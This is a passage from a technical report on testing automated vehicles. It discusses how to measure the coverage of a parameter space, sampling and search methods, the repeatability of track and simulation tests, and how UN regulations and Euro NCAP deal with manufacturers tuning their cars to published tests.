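This makes the method for choosing scenarios more important. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a January 2026 working paper for an annex entitled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach", where ODD stands for operational design domain. Judging by its title, the approach starts from the conditions in which the system will drive. A manufacturer of a motorway system would derive cut-ins from its domain and then have to justify the shortest gap it tested.

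In the running example, an authority can calculate under UN Regulation No. 157 that the specific cut-in rule applies down to a gap of 8.7 m. Under a safety-case approach, the manufacturer instead has to show from traffic data how short the gaps in its domain can be, and justify the reference it uses to judge the outcome. This can be stricter than a fixed threshold if the authority has the data and expertise to challenge the manufacturer's argument, but otherwise the manufacturer in effect sets its own limits.

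Guidance may narrow that freedom. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) accompanies the legal text with explanations and examples, including on performance in nominal and critical situations and the credibility of simulations. The plan was to submit a refined version to the responsible working party in September 2026. Countries can also add their own numbers. At the January session, China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

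## Coverage of the parameter space

After setting each parameter's limits, a tester has to choose which values between them to run. Coverage measures how much of the parameter space the chosen tests exercise. The usual method divides each parameter's range into bins, such as gaps of 5 to 10 m and 10 to 15 m. A cell is a combination of one bin from each parameter, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

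A coverage percentage can only be interpreted alongside the parameters, ranges and bin widths used to calculate it. The logical cut-in scenario described earlier has 2,112 combinations, or 26,404 with steps half as large. Running the same 2,112 tests would cover 100% of the first set but only 8% of the second.

The total number of cells is also debatable, because some cells describe impossible or harmless events. In that logical scenario, 28 of the 72 speed pairs leave the gap constant or growing. Removing them raises the coverage score without adding a test, and a tester under pressure could remove difficult cells on similar grounds. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of standardised evaluation metrics among the field's persistent gaps. Coverage percentages from different teams are therefore rarely comparable.

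### A perfect score from ten tests

A cut-in might be described by six parameters: the automated car's speed, the closing speed, the gap, the lateral speed, the friction and the road curvature. If each is divided into ten bins, there are a million combinations of bins, or cells. A tester could run ten tests, the first with every parameter in its lowest bin, the second with every parameter in its second bin, and so on. These tests would cover every bin of every parameter but only ten of the million cells.

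| What has to occur together | Combinations | Visited by the ten tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Bins of two parameters | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Bins of three parameters | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Bins of all six parameters | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |

The ten tests are also less varied than they look. If the closing speed rises from 10 to 100 km/h while the gap rises from 5 to 50 m, the TTC is 1.8 s in every test. If the automated car's speed also rises from 40 to 130 km/h, the other car always drives at 30 km/h. No test combines a short gap with a high closing speed.

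A published measure has this weakness. The Scenario Coverage Index of Chandra Shekar and Arab averages, over all parameters, the share of bins that the tests have filled:

index = Σ weight of parameter × (bins tested / bins defined)

The index covers five parameters of encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, with weights that add up to 1: the car's speed (7 bins), the other road user's speed (5), the approach angle (8), the initial distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Together, these bins form 15,120 cells. The 1,024 simulated runs scored 1.0, although they cannot have covered more than 7% of the cells, and nine well-chosen runs would have scored the same. Scenarios that experts wrote by hand scored 0.68 and template-based ones 0.82, so both sets left some bins empty, which a few extra runs could have filled.

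Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that their runs included 87% of the critical combinations, such as high speed with a low TTC. This figure is more informative because it counts combinations, but its value depends on how many combinations they classed as critical, which they do not state.

### Full grids

A full grid tests every combination of the chosen parameter values, so it finds any failure that occurs at one of those combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab needed 20 to 25 seconds of computing for each 30-second scenario. At that speed, a million combinations would take one machine 230 to 290 days. On a test track, a grid is feasible only for two or three parameters with a few values each.

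If each parameter is divided into ten bins, every extra parameter multiplies the number of cells by ten, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. This increases the number of tests needed to cover the space and spreads recorded data more thinly. Six parameters give a million cells, of which the 289 cut-ins that de Gelder and colleagues recorded could occupy at most 0.03%, so very little can be learned from them about how common most combinations are. This is one reason to describe a motion curve with only three or four derived parameters. Adding parameters also makes tests more likely to include extreme values. With six parameters, 74% of the cells have at least one parameter in its lowest or highest bin.

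Coarser bins need fewer runs but locate the boundary between passing and failing less precisely. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulates an automated car that finds a truck blocking a T-junction and has to brake or steer round it. The car's speed varied from 30 to 72 km/h and the time to collision (TTC) from 0.25 to 2.95 s. A grid of 25 runs misplaced the boundary by up to 0.5 s compared with a grid of 1,165 runs, which is 7 m at 50 km/h. In 22 cells of the fine grid, the car could not avoid the collision but could make it less severe. The coarse grid would be expected to contain about half of one such case, so it could easily have missed this outcome.

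Testing on a fine grid doesn't show what happens between the grid points unless the tester knows how difficulty changes there. If a longer gap never makes a cut-in harder, a pass at 15 m implies a pass at 17 m. The tester can then find the boundary between passing and failing among ten gaps with four runs instead of ten, by halving the remaining range each time. But the assumption can fail when the outcome depends on timing. In the earlier pedestrian example, a car that drives at 60 km/h without braking hits the pedestrian if the trigger distance is 30 m. At 5 m the car has gone by before the pedestrian reaches its path, and at 40 m the pedestrian has already left it.

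### Combinations of two or three parameters

Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of bins from different parameters, or every group of three, occurs together in at least one test, rather than that every cell is tested. A program builds the list of tests, called a covering array, by choosing tests that each include many combinations not yet covered. A single test of six parameters covers 15 pairs.

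With six parameters of ten bins each, there are a million cells. Any two parameters have 100 combinations of bins, and each test contains only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. Covering all groups of three takes at least 1,000. Both minimums are far below a million, and they stay the same if the tester adds a seventh parameter with ten bins, although the number of tests actually needed may rise a little.

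If a system fails whenever the closing speed is in its highest bin and the gap is in its lowest, an all-pairs test set will expose that failure. It may miss a failure that also requires a slippery road, because 100 tests cover at most 100 of the 1,000 combinations of those three parameters. Failures in cut-ins often depend on three or more parameters. In the running example, with a gap of 15 m and a delay of 0.35 s, the car can brake in time unless the friction coefficient is below about 0.3. An all-pairs set is therefore good for catching simple faults early, but it is weak evidence that a system copes with cut-ins in general.

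### Random sampling from traffic data

Random sampling draws test scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road. De Gelder and colleagues draw from a kernel density estimate, which means picking a recorded event at random and shifting its parameters by a small random amount. They set the spread of the shifts by checking how well each choice predicts recordings left out of the calculation.

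If N independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation come from the same reasoning.

A run of 1,000 simulated cut-ins without a collision shows that the system fails in fewer than 0.3% of cut-ins. De Gelder and colleagues' recordings contain 289 cut-ins in 63 hours, or 4.59 per hour, and at that frequency a 0.3% failure rate would still mean a collision every 73 hours. To show that collisions are rarer than one in 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 138,000 runs without a failure, which would take roughly 36 days to compute on one machine.

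The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is the main advantage of random sampling over a grid. It holds only for traffic like that in the recordings, and only if the simulator reproduces the system's behaviour. Most of the sampled cut-ins are harmless, and a long series of passes gives no information about where the system would begin to fail.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous events more often than they occur and corrects for it afterwards. If p(x) is the probability density of an event x in real traffic and q(x) the density with which the tester draws it, each result receives the weight

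w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the number of tests.

Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the system crashes in 1% of the dangerous ones and never in the others. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 cut-ins, so plain random sampling would need about a million runs to produce ten crashes. If the tester takes half the tests from the dangerous group, 2,000 runs are enough, which is 500 times fewer, because they contain 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and about ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000.

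The saving depends on knowing in advance which cut-ins are harmless. If the system crashed in just one of the 1,000 supposedly harmless tests, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to one in 1,000. Even with no crashes, the 3/N rule would show only that the failure rate in that group is below 0.3%. The 2,000 runs therefore estimate a rate of one in 100,000 but cannot prove it without assuming that those cut-ins are harmless. De Gelder and colleagues add that importance sampling is unlikely to produce emergency braking or reckless cut-ins if the recordings contain none.

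Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Ji and co-workers that learns the distribution of events from recorded car-following. The tester might run 1,000 events from that distribution, keep the 100 most dangerous, and make small changes to them to generate new ones. The method accepts or rejects each change so that the new events remain as likely, relative to one another, as in real traffic. The events at each stage are about ten times rarer than at the last, so five stages, or some 5,000 runs, reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. This works only if danger increases steadily towards the failure. If a system suddenly overlooks a car in an otherwise easy cut-in, the earlier stages give no warning.

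### Searching for failures

Search methods treat testing as an optimisation problem. A program runs a few scenarios, scores each one, for example by its lowest TTC, then changes the parameters of the most dangerous ones and runs them again. Song, Nouri and colleagues review several variants. EpiTESTER uses a genetic algorithm that temporarily freezes the less important parameters, which is one way to reduce the curse of dimensionality. AutoFuzz trains a neural network during the search to predict which changes will cause a new kind of traffic violation. Other methods use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding road users, rewarding them for creating dangerous situations.

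CCTest uses braking and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situations that a vehicle can still manage, and tests the system in them. For the running example, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 s, that would mean a gap just above 8.7 m. A failure in such a situation is easy to interpret, because the vehicle could have avoided it.

Finding a collision proves that the system can fail, which is enough for an engineer to start on a repair. But failing to find one is only weak evidence of safety, because a search with a different starting point or score might have succeeded. The share of runs that end in a collision does not measure risk, because it depends as much on how effective the search is as on the quality of the system. If a search produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, a better search could double that 5% rate on the same system.

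Finding failures and estimating their frequency therefore call for different tests. A tester looking for failures can use any event, however unlikely, as long as the system could have avoided the collision. To estimate how often failures occur, the tester has to know how likely each event is in traffic. Random sampling, importance sampling and subset simulation account for this probability, while grids, covering arrays and most searches do not. The last three can still contribute to an estimate if the tester later assigns a traffic frequency to every cell, but few recordings are large enough to provide these frequencies.

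Finding failures can also conflict with covering the space. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, placed one to five simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99 m road with an approaching automated car. A test ended and counted as interesting when a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Some pedestrians moved at random, while others crossed when the car came near or planned their route towards it. With few pedestrians, the more purposeful ones produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations, partly because their tests ended sooner. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the stopping rule.

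### Building the smallest sufficient set

Several recent proposals try to combine these methods or replace the bins. Arab and colleagues define a minimum scenario set as the smallest one that meets four conditions:

- every cell that the tester tracks contains a required number of tests;
- the tests include the edges of each parameter's bins;
- every combination of two or three influential parameters occurs;
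- each known way in which the system can malfunction receives its own tests.

Finding the smallest set of tests is a hard combinatorial problem, so one proposal is to build the set step by step. The tester starts with the edges, adds a covering array, then adds tests for the malfunctions, and finally draws extra tests at random, in proportion to the square root of an event's frequency. An event 10,000 times rarer than another then appears only 100 times less often in these extra tests, and importance sampling weights correct for this.

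They also calculate how many tests a cell needs before its pass rate is reliable:

tests per cell ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance, each cell needs 185 tests, so a million cells need 185 million. The guarantee applies to each cell separately, although Arab and colleagues present it as covering all cells at once. To keep the chance of exceeding the error in any of the 1,165 cells of their fine grid to 5%, each cell would need 538 tests.

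Their own study ran one simulation in each of these cells. It reports 100% coverage of the parameter space, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods, but the 100% applies only to speed and TTC on a high-friction road. The full study also varied friction in ten steps and passage width in two, giving 39,560 combinations, some of them infeasible. The 1,880 runs are less than 5% of these.

### Covering patterns and rules

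Bins work poorly when the number of road users varies, because each additional car adds its own speed and position. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) instead describe a traffic scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and the links show who follows whom, who drives in a neighbouring lane and who comes the other way. They defined 18 patterns by hand, including cut-ins, cut-outs and queues, and used a program to search for them in larger scenes.

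Researchers compared 17,000 scenes that test vehicles had recorded in six American cities with 2,050 scenes of random traffic in the CARLA simulator. A cut-out at an intersection occurred in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones, which is about six scenes. Simple following made up 31.8% of the recorded scenes and 42.3% of the simulated ones. Among scenes where a car followed another with a third alongside, the simulator also produced too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 m/s.

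This kind of coverage compares the tests with real traffic rather than with a grid, so a tester learns which common situations are missing. It can't reveal rare situations that are also missing from the recordings. The patterns mostly describe single moments, and a short cut-in counts the same as a long one unless the tester examines the distances separately.

A third option is to cover a driving rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule in formal logic, such as keeping a safe distance from a bicycle while overtaking it. The program lists the arrangements of road users in which the rule applies and generates simulations for each one. It also speeds up or slows down the other vehicles so that they stay near the automated car, much like the synchronised road users described earlier. It covered more than twice as much as the best competing method by the most detailed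 of three measures, and matched that method's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. The gain comes from leaving out tests in which the rule never applies. The coverage measures don't include hazards for which nobody has written a rule.

### What practitioners find usable

Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker to find out which of this research is useful in industry. Four of the practitioners drew up 12 open questions about testing, six of which concerned completeness. Five then rated the questions from 1 to 5. The two rated highest, both at 4.40, were how end-to-end systems change testing and how to argue that testing them is complete. In these systems, one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving.

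The researchers selected 17 of 1,389 papers that addressed these two questions. Sixteen are about generating critical scenarios and only one is about completeness. The search covered only end-to-end systems, so the imbalance may be smaller for automated driving in general. Still, it fits the wider pattern of more work on finding failures than on measuring what remains untested.

The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant. They valued CCTest highly because differences between versions of a system are clearest near the limit of what is possible. They already used techniques similar to subset simulation, and said its main limitation was the large number of parameters. They were sceptical of methods that reward any violation of a requirement, such as speeding, because the resulting scenarios were hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. Complicated toolchains also deterred them.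 Many of their own scenarios were recordings that they could not freely alter.

The only paper on completeness describes SAFR-AV, which starts from skills the system needs, such as changing lanes, collects matching recordings and learns how their parameters vary together. The practitioners liked it but still had basic questions about what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it and how the figure relates to safety. These are the views of one company, and only five people did the rating. Even so, the last question is serious for any regulator who receives a coverage percentage, since none of the measures above converts into a crash rate.

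### Parameters that nobody listed

The strongest reason for caution about coverage scores is that they leave out any parameter not on the list. Chandra Shekar and Arab's index does not include light or weather, so a test programme run only in sunshine would also have scored 1.0. Yet in some of their pedestrian runs in low light and rain, the system detected people late and braked sharply or swerved.

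A tester also cannot show that a list of parameters is complete. Zhang and colleagues call a parameter an influential factor if it may affect the performance of at least one driving function. In their terms, an operational design domain contains all such factors and their possible combinations, and they know of no method that defines such a domain completely.

Adding a parameter increases the number of tests more with some methods than with others. Adding light at three levels triples the size of a full grid, but the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs of values stays at 100. The 3/N bound does not change either, provided that the tester samples light as it occurs in traffic. Driving on real roads also samples the unlisted parameters, whereas a simulator holds them at the values its programmers chose.

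Comparing simulated scenarios with crash data is one way to look for omissions. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compared 1,049 simulated collisions from the public collection DeepScenario with 282 reports of real collisions involving self-driving cars in California. The comparison covered weather, lighting, road surface, unusual road conditions and type of collision. The distributions differed significantly, but the simulated collisions resembled the real ones by a distance measure.

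These results are compatible, because each simulated collision can have a real counterpart even if the proportions of different collisions are unrealistic. Some of the difference comes from DeepScenario itself, which has only sunny and rainy weather, two times of day and no roadworks. A comparison like this quickly reveals missing conditions, but its five attributes do not include speed, gap or TTC, so it cannot show whether the simulated cut-ins were as short as real ones.

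**Representativeness measures** deal with the numerical values. The score that de Gelder and colleagues used to choose the number of derived parameters is based on the Wasserstein distance, the least total "movement" needed to turn one set of events into another. With D as that distance, the score is

D(generated, held back) + 0.25 × [D(generated, held back) − D(generated, used to build the method)]

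The second term is the penalty for copying. Resampling the recorded braking events unchanged gave a small distance, because real events resemble each other, but a large penalty. The resulting score was about 0.97, worse than the 0.84 for new events based on four parameters. The factor of 0.25 comes from a test with artificial data, where the true distance was known. For cut-ins, the correlation between the score and the true distance was 0.82 without the penalty and almost 0.99 with the best factor, about 0.27.

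A good score means the generated events are as varied as the recorded ones in the quantities the recordings contain. For the cut-ins, these are speeds, positions and duration, so a set of events could score well even if it included no wet roads. The score also averages over all events, so it is a poor check on the rare, severe ones.

Replaying recorded events avoids having to choose parameters for the other vehicles' motion, since the recording includes every hesitation and change of speed. It still omits whatever the sensors did not capture, and de Gelder and colleagues point out that covering the full variety of traffic by replay alone would take an unrealistic amount of data. If a system passed all 289 of their cut-ins, the 3/N rule would put its failure rate below about 1%, which still allows up to one collision every 21 hours.

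New recordings can also be used to check the list itself. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's comparison, the 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users apparently belonged to no pattern on the list. A tester can check parameters the same way, by looking in each newly recorded event for anything the description leaves out. If 1,000 new cut-ins from the same kind of traffic add nothing, the same rule puts the chance that the next one will below 0.3%. This guarantee is modest and depends on someone noticing what is new.

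## Repeatable and reproducible tests

Testers must be able to rerun a concrete scenario, for example to check a surprising result, compare two software versions or settle a dispute with the manufacturer. A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same scenario again with the same set-up, and reproducible if another team gets it on a different track or in a different simulator.

Repeatability and reproducibility describe the scenario, not the outcome. If the other car cuts in identically ten times and the automated car brakes late once, the test is repeatable and the system is inconsistent, which is a useful finding. If the gap also varied by a metre between runs, nobody can tell whether the gap or the system caused the late braking.

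### Small errors on the track

On a track, the crew has to control the speeds and paths of both cars, and the start and shape of the manoeuvre. Annex 5 of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the manufacturer's recommended tyre pressure and a constant load throughout the test. It sets no tolerances for speed, position or timing.

The next table shows the effect of such tolerances on the running example, in which the trigger distance is 25 m and the system brakes 0.35 s after lane intrusion. An observer beside the track would hardly notice the added errors. Their sizes are assumptions, and a crew with driving robots and satellite positioning should usually stay within them.

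| Error | Gap at lane intrusion | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| Automated car 1 km/h too fast | 14.7 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| Other car starts to drift 0.1 s late | 14.2 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| Other car starts 10 cm too far from the lane marking | 14.2 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| True gap 0.5 m shorter than the measured one | 14.5 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Other car slows at 0.3 m/s² after lane intrusion | 15.0 m | 3.3 m/s² |
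| All five together | 12.4 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| All five in the opposite direction | 17.4 m | 1.9 m/s² |

Random errors rarely all act in the same direction, so most runs would be much closer to 2.9 m/s². Constant errors, such as a trigger that always fires late, are worse because repeating the test does not average them out.

Two braking tests can meet the same UN requirement and still differ in difficulty. The regulation requires the car ahead to brake to a standstill at a "mean fully developed deceleration" of at least 6 m/s². UN braking rules calculate this average between 80% and 10% of the initial speed, which leaves out the start of the braking. A car that takes 2 s to build up to 6 m/s² from 100 km/h loses just over 20 km/h in that time, so almost the whole build-up falls outside the average. A sudden stop and a gradual one therefore both count as 6 m/s², although a car following 15 m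 behind must brake at 5.5 m/s² in the first case and 4.0 m/s² in the second. Since 6 m/s² is only a minimum, another authority could use 8 m/s², which would raise the deceleration needed behind the sudden stop from 5.5 to 7.2 m/s².

The surface and the target vehicle also need to be specified. *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) is a current protocol from Euro NCAP, the consumer body that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings. It covers systems that help a human driver avoid a crash, but the track methods are much the same for automated vehicles. The protocol describes friction by the highest deceleration of a standard reference tyre, rolling at 64.4 km/h on a surface without added water. This allows tracks to be compared, though the test car's tyres may grip better or worse than the reference tyre.

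Euro NCAP's target is a dummy car built to the 2021 edition of ISO 19206-3. The UN regulation refers to the 2018 edition and also accepts an ordinary production car. A radar or camera may respond differently to these targets. The regulation requires the approval documents to identify the target precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it.

In the European Commission's valet parking tests, EU law allows the object on a ramp to stand anywhere within a 1 m stretch. This tolerance matters if the slope hides the object until the car is close, because a car that can stop within 2 m from about 12 km/h can stop within 3 m from about 15 km/h.

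### Errors near a threshold

Errors of this size hardly matter in an easy test, but they determine the result close to the limit of what the system can do. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when an obstacle is meant to appear 30 m ahead, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. The car stops 1 m short of the obstacle. If the trigger fires 0.1 s late, the car travels another 1.7 m before the obstacle appears and hits it at 10 km/h.

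In a cut-in, speed errors can also change the pass criterion. If each car's speed may be off by 1 km/h, the closing speed in the example lies between 28 and 32 km/h, and the limit in paragraph 5.2.5.2 of the UN regulation lies between 7.8 and 9.7 m instead of at 8.7 m. A tester who aims for a 9 m gap therefore cannot know in advance whether the rule will apply. Calculating the limit for each run from the measured speeds, rather than the planned ones, solves this problem.

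A single run is weak evidence when a system is close to the boundary between passing and failing. Suppose the gap is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 9.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the system needs at least 8.7 m to pass. It will pass 84% of runs, and its chance of passing five in a row is 42%. Two laboratories that each test the same car once, using the same test description, would disagree about 27% of the time.

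### Why simulations differ

Simulation removes the variation caused by wind and tired test drivers, but the same parameter values can still give different results. Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. Flakiness in driving simulations has several common causes.

A simulator advances in time steps and typically checks its triggers once per step. In the running example the gap shrinks by 0.83 m in each 0.1 s step, so a trigger set at 25 m may fire anywhere between 25 and 24.2 m. If the cars start 100 m apart, the gap is exactly 25 m at the 9 s check, so a tiny rounding error determines whether the other car starts to drift immediately or 0.1 s later. The same program on the same computer will usually round the same way each time, so the test is repeatable, but another simulator may round differently.

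The time step also affects the motion itself. A simulator overestimates the braking distance if it moves the car through each step at the car's speed at the start of the step, and underestimates it if it uses the speed at the end. In the example, the braking distances from these two methods differ by 0.8 m with steps of 0.1 s and by 0.08 m with steps of 0.01 s.

Simulations use random numbers for sensor noise, surrounding traffic and when pedestrians step out. Fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates all the others, gives the same sequence each time. But adding one car to the traffic can shift the sequence for every other road user, so a small change to the scenario may alter much more than the tester intended. Testing with one fixed seed also covers only one of many possible encounters.

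The driving system and the simulator often run as separate programs. If the simulator does not wait for the system's output, the delay depends on how busy the computer is. In the example, if a system that normally responds in 0.05 s takes 0.15 s on an overloaded machine, the car travels another 0.83 m before reacting. Making the simulator wait removes this variation, but it also leaves the system's real computing time out of the test, so a system too slow for the road could pass. The tester then has to measure the delay on the car's own computer and add it to the simulation.

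End-to-end systems make errors harder to trace. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an October 2026 paper for the UN working group, Japan's concerns about these systems include difficulties with reproducibility and limited insight into how they reach decisions.

Flaky runs are easy to miss because many studies run each scenario only once. Glasmacher and colleagues ran each crossroads scenario once per system, and Arab and colleagues ran one test in each cell of their fine grid. Totals over so many runs are probably robust, because the few results that flip from pass to fail will partly cancel out those that flip the other way. The exact boundary between passing and failing is less certain.

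Running each scenario twice is not enough to find those with inconsistent results. A scenario that passes 84% of the time gives two different results in only 27% of pairs of runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing both a pass and a failure, the tester needs 18 runs. That many runs is practical in a simulator if the tester reserves the repeats for scenarios near the pass/fail boundary, where the result is most likely to change.

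### Checking a simulation against the track

The UN regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer has to show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. The authority may check this with its own track or road results, and simulation may not replace the physical tests in Annexes 5 and 6. A June 2026 proposal to change the newer global rules, listed by UNECE, would require documenting the scope of each simulation toolchain and identifying its limitations.

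Neither the old rule nor the proposal as summarised gives a figure for how close the match must be. Checking only that the simulation and the real test agree on passes and failures is a weak test of the simulation. Suppose a car's brakes take 0.6 s to build up to 7.6 m/s² and the simulator lets them act at once. The simulated car needs about 2.4 m less room than the real one. Both avoid the collision at a gap of 15 m, so the simulation looks correct, but at 9 m only the simulated car stops in time.

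A better check of a simulator against track tests compares the curves of speed, gap and deceleration throughout the event, both near the boundary and in easy cases. It should also compare the spread of results. If ten track runs vary by 0.5 m and ten simulated runs are identical, the simulator may be right on average but still give too sharp a boundary.

### What another team needs to know

Annex 5 requires the authority to record its chosen parameters in a way that allows "traceability and repeatability of the test setup". For tests on public roads, Annex 6 requires only traceability, which is realistic because nobody can make ordinary drivers behave the same way twice. In these tests, the authority must keep visible changes to the test car, such as extra sensors, to a minimum so that other drivers do not react to them.

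The regulation gives some of the definitions that a second team needs to reproduce a test. In a cut-in, the gap runs from the rearmost point of the other vehicle to the foremost point of the automated one. The "offset" is the sideways distance between the two centrelines, expressed as a percentage with 50 percentage points added, so an offset of 50% means that the target is exactly in line with the automated vehicle. A team that took 50% to mean half a car's width to the side would set up a different test.

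Speed needs a definition too. For its speed assistance tests, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) averages the car's actual speed over 20 s, starting 10 s after the car first comes within 10 km/h of the speed selected for the test. The displayed speed can't be used instead, because European speedometers may read too high. If the automated car holds a displayed 100 km/h but actually drives at 96 km/h, the closing speed in the example falls from 30 to 26 km/h and, with a gap of 15 m at lane intrusion, the required deceleration falls from 2.9 to 2.1 m/s².

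A record that lets another team rebuild the running example would contain at least the following:

- the measured speeds of both cars, 100 and 70 km/h, and how long each had held its speed before the trigger;
- the gap of 25 m, the two points between which the crew measured it, and that it applies when the drift begins and not at lane intrusion;
- the type of trigger, how often the equipment checks it, and the measured delay before the other car moves;
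- the shape of the lane change, here a constant 1 m/s for 3.6 s, with the lane width, the car's width and its starting position;
- what the other car does afterwards, such as holding 70 km/h for another 10 s;
- the surface, tyres, load and target, and the version of the driving software.

The regulation helps with the last item, because the manufacturer defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. The authority must also document any changes made to the system to make it work on the test track, such as altered map data, with evidence of any influence on the results.

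Test reports can easily omit what the other car does if the trigger never fires because the automated car has slowed down. The other car might stay in its lane, cut in anyway after 30 s or reach the end of the track, and each of these is a different test. The report also has to state whether such a run counts as a pass, a failure or neither. Otherwise, one team could give a cautious system a perfect score while another records no valid result.

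Recorded data are more useful if laboratories store them in the same format. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Assessment Criteria Calculation* prescribes even the folder names, and each test's name must include the year, manufacturer and model.

### Fixed values and tuning to the test

Suppose an authority published one cut-in test, at 100 and 70 km/h with a gap of 15 m, and used it for every car. The results would be easy to compare, and any laboratory could check them. But a manufacturer could adjust its system until it passed that test and neglect cut-ins at 12 m or 80 km/h. This could happen unintentionally, because engineers who run the same test every night tend to fix the faults it reveals and miss the others.

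Varying the values makes this harder. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Euro NCAP researchers and partners, describes how Euro NCAP widened the ranges of its scenario parameters and added "robustness layers". These layers reflect uncertainties of real traffic and reward systems that work outside ideal test conditions. Euro NCAP's bulletin *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets the conditions for checking them, including speed and initial position. A manufacturer can still prepare for published variations, but it then has to make the system work across a range of values instead of at one.

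Under the UN regulation, the authority can choose the test values because the requirements apply to any combination within the system's limits. The cut-in formula, for example, gives a limit for every pair of speeds, so the authority does not need a separate pass mark for each test.

The disadvantage is that two authorities can approve two cars on quite different evidence. Under the 1958 agreement behind the regulation, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer has a reason to look for the authority with the easiest tests. A reader could not rank the cars from the two reports either, since one car may have been tested with a 20 m gap and the other with a 10 m gap.

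Several remedies reduce this conflict but do not end it. Repeating each test helps separate luck from ability, but a few runs are not enough. At 95% confidence, five passes in five runs are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 55%, and ten passes in ten runs with a rate as low as 74%. If one car passes nine runs out of ten and another passes seven, the difference may be due to chance, because two cars that each pass 80% of runs in the long term would differ by at least two passes in about 39% of such comparisons. Reports should therefore give the number of runs and the pass rate, not just "pass".

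The number of acceptable failures depends on the requirement. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on systems that assist a human driver, makes a distinction that would also be useful for automated vehicles. If the system "shall" do something, it has to do it in every relevant test, but if it "shall aim to" do something, the regulation accepts that disturbances may cause varying results.

Another remedy is to publish the range but keep the values secret until after the test. An authority could announce gaps of 10 to 25 m, draw five at random, seal the list before the first run and publish it with the results. The manufacturer cannot prepare for particular values, and the authority cannot choose harder ones for a particular company. Each retest needs a new draw, because the manufacturer will know the old values.

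Cars tested with different randomly drawn parameters can still be compared if the report gives the difficulty of each run. A gap of 15 m at a closing speed of 30 km/h and one of 38 m at 50 km/h both require a deceleration of 2.9 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. An authority could compare pass rates within bands of required deceleration, as long as visibility and friction were also similar. Statistical models can estimate the results for some of the parameter values that were not tested. *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios* (Schütt, 2024) searches simulated scenarios for critical areas with a model that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions.

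The best arrangement is probably a few fixed, published tests that every car takes and a larger number of random ones. Comparing the results also exposes tuning. If a car passes 95% of the published tests but 70% of random ones of equal difficulty, its developers have most likely tuned it to the published values.

### The 2026 proposal on variation by assessors

Under the new UN Regulation No. 185, manufacturers submit their own test evidence and an assessor checks it, partly through confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the standards body SAE proposed wording on how far the assessor may depart from the manufacturer's scenarios. According to UNECE's listing, the assessor could point out situations missing from the evidence, ask for more tests, and call for changes to the initial conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions. These changes could extend to the edge of the operational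 design domain, and beyond it to examine how the system behaves there.

The proposal required variations to be reasonable, to suit the test tools' capabilities, and to allow comparison with the manufacturer's first results or the system's expected behaviour. The extra evidence would come under "agreed upon protocols", so the manufacturer would know what to test in advance. This helps find gaps in the evidence but protects less against tuning than an unannounced test. A companion proposal by SAE, also listed by UNECE, described confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests, except for real-world tests that cannot be replicated precisely.

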